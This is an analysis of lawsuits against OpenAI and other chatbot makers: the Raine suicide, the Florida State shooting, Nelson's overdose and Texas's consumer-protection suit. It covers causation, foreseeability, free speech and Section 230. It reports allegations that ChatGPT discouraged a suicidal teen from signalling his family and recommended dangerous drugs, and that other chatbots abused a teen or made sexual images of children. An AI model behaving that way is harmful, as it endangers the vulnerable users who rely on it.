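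The objection combines four claims: ChatGPT did not cause the harm, OpenAI could not have foreseen it, the user misused the product, and the law protects ChatGPT's answers as speech. OpenAI could be wrong about one and right about another. Here is a rough judgement of how much each claim helps the company in three of the cases:

| OpenAI's argument | Adam Raine's suicide | Florida State shooting | Sam Nelson's overdose |
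|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT did not cause it | Uncertain | Strong | Fairly weak |
| OpenAI could not foresee it | Weak | Uncertain | Weak |
| The user misused ChatGPT | Weak | Fairly strong | Weak |
| The answers are protected speech | Fairly weak | Strong | Uncertain |

### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

A plaintiff who sues over a death does not have to prove that ChatGPT was its only cause. The plaintiff must usually show that the death would probably (a chance of more than 50%) not have happened without the company's conduct, and that the conduct played a substantial part in it.

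Suppose that if ChatGPT had refused to answer Nelson's last question, there was a 30% chance that he would have taken Xanax that night anyway. Suppose that the answer he got raised this to 60%. (Both numbers are invented.) If the answer could only have encouraged him, the chance that it made the difference, given that he took the drug, is

(60 − 30) / 60 = 50%.

An answer is therefore the probable cause only if it more than doubles the risk. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1997, in a case about a medicine that parents blamed for birth defects.

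Nelson's parents can point to a direct link between ChatGPT's answer and what he did, since he asked about a drug, ChatGPT recommended it and he took it. But he had apparently mixed the same two substances before. If he would have taken Xanax anyway four times out of five, no answer could have doubled the risk. Whether the answer made a difference also depends largely on what ChatGPT should have done instead. Simply refusing might have changed little, but asking about alcohol and warning him plainly might have stopped him.

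The argument works much better for the shooting. Phoenix Ikner, whom prosecutors have charged with the murders, had access to guns and knew the campus. If ChatGPT's answers raised the chance of an attack from 95% to 96%, the same formula gives about 1%. That calculation covers only the answers, but PBS reports that Joshi also faults OpenAI for not building a guardrail to alert someone that police might need to investigate. To answer that, OpenAI has to argue that an alert would have come too late or that nobody would have acted on it.

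Raine's case is harder to judge. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the causal link between someone else's negligence and the death, although they made exceptions. By his own account, Raine had also had suicidal thoughts for years. But ChatGPT advised him against leaving a sign for his family, and OpenAI cannot say that he would have found that advice on another website.

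### What OpenAI could foresee

In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the attack.

OpenAI almost certainly foresaw that some of its many users would be violent. A carmaker does not know which of its customers will crash, but it fits seat belts because some of them will. That general knowledge is enough to support a complaint about ChatGPT's design, but OpenAI would have had a duty to warn only if it had some reason to worry about Ikner in particular.

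American law does not generally require people to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision that requires a therapist to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Ikner told ChatGPT some of the things a patient might tell a therapist. But a therapist is trained to assess patients and meets them in person, while Joshi alleges that no OpenAI employee ever reviewed Ikner's messages. If courts extended the duty to any company whose software processes private messages, it could cover email and search engines too. This argument against a duty is much weaker for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because OpenAI's staff read the messages and discussed calling the police.

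OpenAI would struggle to argue that the harm to Raine and Nelson was unforeseeable. Raine told ChatGPT repeatedly that he wanted to die, and OpenAI had written instructions for conversations with suicidal users. Nelson named the substances, and his parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had already recorded a severe drug problem. OpenAI could answer that its software had this information but its employees did not. That would be an odd defence for a company that sells the software's ability to understand what people tell it. Still, courts will have to decide when a company knows something that only its chatbot has processed.

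In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and that he would use it again to plan threats. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), California judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing on 6 May. The emergency order did not make OpenAI liable for anything the man had done. But the judge was willing to make the company act on what the man might do, at least once someone had identified him and the company only had to leave his account locked.

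### Misuse and the terms of use

OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and its policies forbid using ChatGPT to harm oneself or others. OpenAI relied on these rules in a filing in the Raine case. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and said, in a statement quoted by Metz, that OpenAI was blaming Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

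Edelson has the stronger argument. OpenAI can defend its instruction to keep talking to suicidal users as humane, but it can't easily also call a suicidal boy's conversation an unauthorised use. Under product liability law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse, which is why medicine bottles have caps that toddlers can't open. A rule in the terms of use is weak protection for suicidal teenagers, who are very unlikely to read it.

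OpenAI would have a better case if a user deliberately misled ChatGPT about why he was asking. A locksmith who opens a door for a convincing liar is less to blame than one who never asks whose house it is. OpenAI's responsibility would still depend on how easy the safeguards were to get around and whether the user's earlier messages showed that he was lying.

Using ChatGPT to prepare a murder is misuse by any definition, and the people suing OpenAI don't need to excuse it. Joshi named Ikner as a defendant alongside OpenAI. Ikner has pleaded not guilty, so a criminal court has yet to decide even his responsibility. Nelson's use was much closer to what OpenAI wants from its customers, because OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for health questions. He did ask not to hear about the dangers, and a jury might hold that against him, though a doctor would have ignored the request.

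The objection tends to assume that either the user or the company is responsible, but American civil courts can divide the blame. Suppose a California jury put Nelson's parents' loss at $10 million and found him 60% responsible and OpenAI 40%. His share would reduce the award to

$10 million × 0.40 = $4 million.

In Texas, they would get nothing, because a plaintiff there cannot recover damages if their side bears more than half of the responsibility. The argument that users are responsible could therefore help OpenAI far more in a private Texas lawsuit than in the California cases. It is much weaker when the state sues for penalties, because Texas is not claiming compensation on Nelson's behalf.

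### Protected speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and an award of damages can count as punishment. The free-speech group FIRE (Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression) raises this concern in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), submitted in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI. If writers could lose a fortune whenever a reader acted badly, they would avoid many lawful subjects, and a cautious AI company would do the same.

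Older cases suggest how the argument might work for each of the three harms. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers relied on it, ate mushrooms they had picked and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book. The facts are uncomfortably close to Nelson's case, but every reader of the encyclopedia got the same information, whereas ChatGPT gave its recommendation to one person who had described his situation. The judges also suggested in passing that software that fails to work as intended might count as a product.

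The closest comparison to Raine is the case of a Massachusetts teenager who pressed her boyfriend, by text and telephone, to kill himself. The state's highest court upheld her manslaughter conviction in 2019 and rejected her free-speech defence. Encouragement aimed at one vulnerable person therefore gets less free-speech protection than a general discussion of suicide. But a chatbot has no intentions of its own for a court to examine, so the comparison is more useful for judging the effect of the words than for assigning blame.

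OpenAI's speech argument is strongest for the Florida State answers. They were mostly ordinary facts, which courts rarely hold anyone liable for publishing. In 1997 a federal appeals court let a suit proceed against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded, for the sake of argument, that it meant to help murderers. Nobody has shown that OpenAI had a similar intent. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, Joshi told the court in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not protect the company. A ruling on OpenAI's motion would bear directly on Texas's use of the same shooting.

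The most relevant decision so far is in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. She alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had abused him sexually and emotionally and that he had become obsessed with them. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that a chatbot's output is speech and that the First Amendment protects even speech that allegedly leads to suicide (Futurism).

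In May 2025, US District Judge Anne Conway refused to accept the companies' free-speech defence at such an early stage. She found that they had not sufficiently explained why text generated by a language model is speech. AP News' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025) describes the defence as rejected "at least for now", and Conway did leave room for the companies to raise it again with more evidence. She also let product liability claims go ahead where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never gave a final answer.

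Conway's distinction helps Texas because weak age checks and safeguards that fail in long conversations are features of the app. It is harder to apply to a single bad answer, such as ChatGPT recommending a dangerous drug, because the defect is the expression itself.

### Section 230

Section 230 could give OpenAI a separate defence. It protects a company from being treated as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". The law defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

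OpenAI's model composes its answers, so OpenAI is at least partly responsible for them in the ordinary sense of these words. The company could correctly point out that the model learned from other people's writing and that the user's prompt shapes each reply, but a newspaper columnist who learns from other writers and answers readers' letters is still responsible for the column. The argument would be stronger when ChatGPT quotes a web page than when it tells a boy that it is still his friend.

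Even companies that host other people's content have had trouble using Section 230 against complaints about design. In February 2026, Judge Beth McGowen of the Santa Clara County Superior Court tentatively ruled that Section 230 did not bar California's claim that TikTok's algorithms keep children scrolling to raise profits (Bloomberg Law, *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*, 2026). A tentative ruling by a California court does not bind courts in Texas. But if TikTok can be sued over how it presents other people's videos, OpenAI will struggle to argue that Section 230 shields it from suits over text its own model wrote.

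### The California and Florida cases

The orders described here from the California cases against OpenAI are about procedure. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court grouped the Raine, Enneking and Brooks lawsuits with others. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports twelve cases in all. The plaintiffs argue that ChatGPT is an unreasonably dangerous product.

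Grouping the cases saves work but does not decide liability. It does make some rulings more important, because one judge can now decide questions that all the cases share, such as whether ChatGPT is a product. Questions about a particular person, such as whether Raine would have died anyway, will still need separate answers.

A federal case over a man, apparently Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself is going ahead separately from the state proceedings. US District Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause it in favour of those proceedings, because they would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He was deciding which court should hear the dispute, not whether OpenAI is responsible for the killing. A state judge and a federal judge could now reach different conclusions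 about the same kind of conversation.

Florida's suit would test user responsibility more directly than the Texas one, because it claims negligence and defective design and seeks damages, so it will have to address causation. It also seeks to hold Altman personally liable for what Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called "the harm he has caused" (Washington Examiner, *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, 2026). The objection is strongest against this claim, because both the user's decision and the work of many employees stand between Altman and any death. It would be easier to hold him liable for his own public statements about ChatGPT.

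### Why Texas may not need to prove that anyone was harmed

Texas has mostly avoided this problem by choosing different claims. It challenges how OpenAI designed ChatGPT, how it advertised the product's safety and, according to Bot Mutiny, its failure to warn of the dangers. These claims concern what OpenAI did or failed to do before any user typed a question.

The DTPA bans "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in trade. It lets both consumers and the attorney general sue, but not on the same terms. Bracewell and Syed (2026), in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos*, explain how broadly Paxton's office reads its own powers:

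| What the plaintiff must show | A consumer | The attorney general, on the state's reading |
|---|---|---|
| A deceptive practice | Yes, and usually one on the Act's list | Yes, including practices not on the list |
| A consumer relied on it | Yes | No |
| A consumer suffered harm | Yes | No |
| The lawsuit is in the public interest | No | Yes |

The difference makes sense if the two kinds of lawsuit have different purposes. A consumer sues for compensation, so she has to show a loss. The state sues to stop and punish deception, and it would be strange if it had to wait for someone to get hurt. An advertisement that says a smoke alarm was tested when it wasn't is false even if no customer ever has a fire.

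Texas made this argument explicitly in its 2025 suit against the gaming platform Roblox, writing that the state "is not required to allege injuries" when it seeks civil penalties. It also cited a 2009 blog post and a 2013 magazine interview to show what Roblox had told the public. If Texas takes the same approach with OpenAI, almost anything the company or Altman has said about ChatGPT's safety could become evidence, including remarks that no Texan acted on.

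On the state's reading, some weaknesses in Texas's examples matter much less. Nelson lived in California and died before OpenAI's known health advertising came out, but Texas can still use his chat log to show that ChatGPT gave advice about drugs that was unsafe whether or not he followed it.

The user's choices then have little bearing on whether OpenAI broke the law. A jury could compare OpenAI's public assurances with the company's test results and decide that "safe" was misleading, even if it believed that without ChatGPT, Ikner would still have attacked the university and Raine would still have died.

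For the same reason, a verdict for Texas would establish that OpenAI misled the public, and perhaps how often, but not that ChatGPT killed anyone. Paxton's successor could not honestly present it as proof that it did. Families who wanted compensation would still have to prove causation in their own cases.

A recent verdict against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how much money such a claim can bring in. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) reports that New Mexico sued Meta under its unfair practices law over the exploitation of children. In March 2026, a jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, for a total of $375 million. That works out at

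$375,000,000 / $5,000 = 75,000 violations.

At the Texas maximum of $10,000 each, the same number of violations would cost OpenAI $750 million. The verdict went against Meta even though the people who exploit children on a social network are also users who chose to commit crimes. But New Mexico's law is not the DTPA, and Meta was hosting other people's messages, so the case is a guide to what juries may do but not a precedent for Texas.

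### Where OpenAI can still resist

Bracewell and Syed are lawyers at Yetter Coleman, which represented Google against Texas, so they have some reason to describe the state's powers as alarmingly broad. They present the reading in the table as the attorney general's interpretation, which courts could narrow.

TikTok has been testing one limit of the DTPA, which defines a consumer as someone who seeks or acquires goods or services "by purchase or lease". TikTok argues that people who use a free app do neither. An appeals court turned down its request for early intervention on 8 January 2026, and the Texas Supreme Court had not decided the question when Bracewell and Syed wrote in February. If TikTok is right, OpenAI could use the same argument for free accounts, though paying subscribers would still count as consumers. That would be a problem for Texas because its sharpest complaint about age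 checks concerns the free version.

OpenAI could also question whether the case belongs in this court. In January 2025, a Texas appeals court found that allegedly misleading statements by Google did not give Texas courts jurisdiction over the company, because its employees had directed them from outside the state. Altman could try a similar defence, since he made his best-known remarks about ChatGPT on national television and podcasts. TikTok got its cases moved from Galveston County to Travis County by arguing that having users in a county does not amount to doing business there. Either argument could delay Texas's case by a year, though neither would show that ChatGPT is safe.

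OpenAI can argue that nobody takes a phrase like "experts in your pocket" literally, and that courts generally forgive vague boasts. A specific claim about how the safeguards work would be riskier for the company. OpenAI will also point to its notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but most people would understand that as a warning about wrong facts, not a warning that the chatbot might help them write a suicide note.

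Evidence about the deaths could become a problem for Texas at trial. If the state does not have to prove harm, OpenAI can ask why jurors should hear about murdered students and a dead boy, since that evidence would anger them whether or not an advertisement was misleading. Texas would answer that the cases show how ChatGPT behaved. That is a good reason to admit the chat logs, but a much weaker reason to dwell on the deaths that followed.

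Free speech would matter again when the court considered remedies. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, so OpenAI cannot use it to defend a misleading claim about safety. But Texas also wants an evaluator to approve each new model before Texans can use it. If ChatGPT's answers count as speech, this approval requirement looks a lot like requiring a licence to publish, which American courts have long distrusted.

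A court may never decide whether OpenAI deceived anyone. Bracewell and Syed note that DTPA cases against technology companies tend to settle before the parties litigate the penalties, as Google's did in May 2025 for $1.375 billion. OpenAI could also settle by paying and changing some settings.

### Paxton, Musk and Grok

Some doubts about the suit concern Paxton, who brought it. He was the Republican candidate for the US Senate and sued 11 days before the election. His campaign had benefited from Elon Musk's money, and Musk's chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT.

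*Inside Elon Musk's massive Texas rescue mission* (Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Musk's team approached Republicans in late August about the Texas race, which the party feared losing. In September, Musk gave $158 million to the main super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums) supporting Republican Senate candidates. CBS News' *Elon Musk donates over $150 million to Senate GOP group* describes the donation as help for Paxton.

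Grok caused its own scandal by letting users make fake pornographic images from photographs, including photographs of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation. Klibanoff points out that Texas has taken no action against Musk. Her report includes no answer to this from Paxton's office, only its claim that OpenAI's greed caused the harms.

The contrast with Grok is the most troubling part. Paxton says he is protecting children from unsafe AI, and a chatbot that produces sexual images of children is a much clearer danger to them than one that weakens their essay writing. There could be an innocent explanation, such as an unannounced investigation by his office, but he has not given one.

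However, Paxton was suing technology companies long before Musk's donation. He sued TikTok in 2024, and in May 2026 alone he sued Netflix, Meta and Discord. He also began investigating the chatbot company Character.AI in December 2024, and the law firm Hudson Cook describes a later investigation into whether AI developers were misleading children into thinking they were getting real therapy. A suit against the maker of the most popular chatbot was a likely next step for him, regardless of who funded his campaign.

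The dates also count against the idea that Musk's money produced the allegations. Florida's lawyers had published most of the text by 1 June, almost three months before Musk's team approached Republicans about the race. Eight more states sued OpenAI nine days before Texas did. At most, the campaign could explain why Paxton filed when he did and why he left Grok alone. One of Paxton's outside lawyers, Tony Buzbee, defended him in his 2023 impeachment, which also invites suspicion, but the other, Ashley Keller, had already brought Florida's case.

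James Talarico beat Paxton on 3 November and became the first Democrat elected to represent Texas in the Senate since 1988 (Cobler, 2026, *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough*). Another Democrat, Nathan Johnson, won the race to succeed Paxton as attorney general and will be the first Democrat to run the office in almost 30 years (Klibanoff, 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general’s office in big upset*).

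Johnson will inherit the case when he takes office in January 2027. He could continue it with the same lawyers, drop the weaker allegations, settle, or withdraw the suit. He did not benefit from Musk's money, which went to the other party, so the objection about motive will be much weaker if he continues the suit. He could also answer the complaint about selective enforcement by investigating Grok.

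Even if Paxton sued purely to please a donor, that would not change what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine or what OpenAI's tests found. Those records come from families, police and the company. A bad motive would be a reason to check how the state selected and quoted its evidence, and to watch the terms of any settlement, because an attorney general has more freedom to do a favour in a settlement than in a jury trial. The petition's errors about Nelson's home and the Tumbler Ridge deaths are already enough reason to check the evidence.
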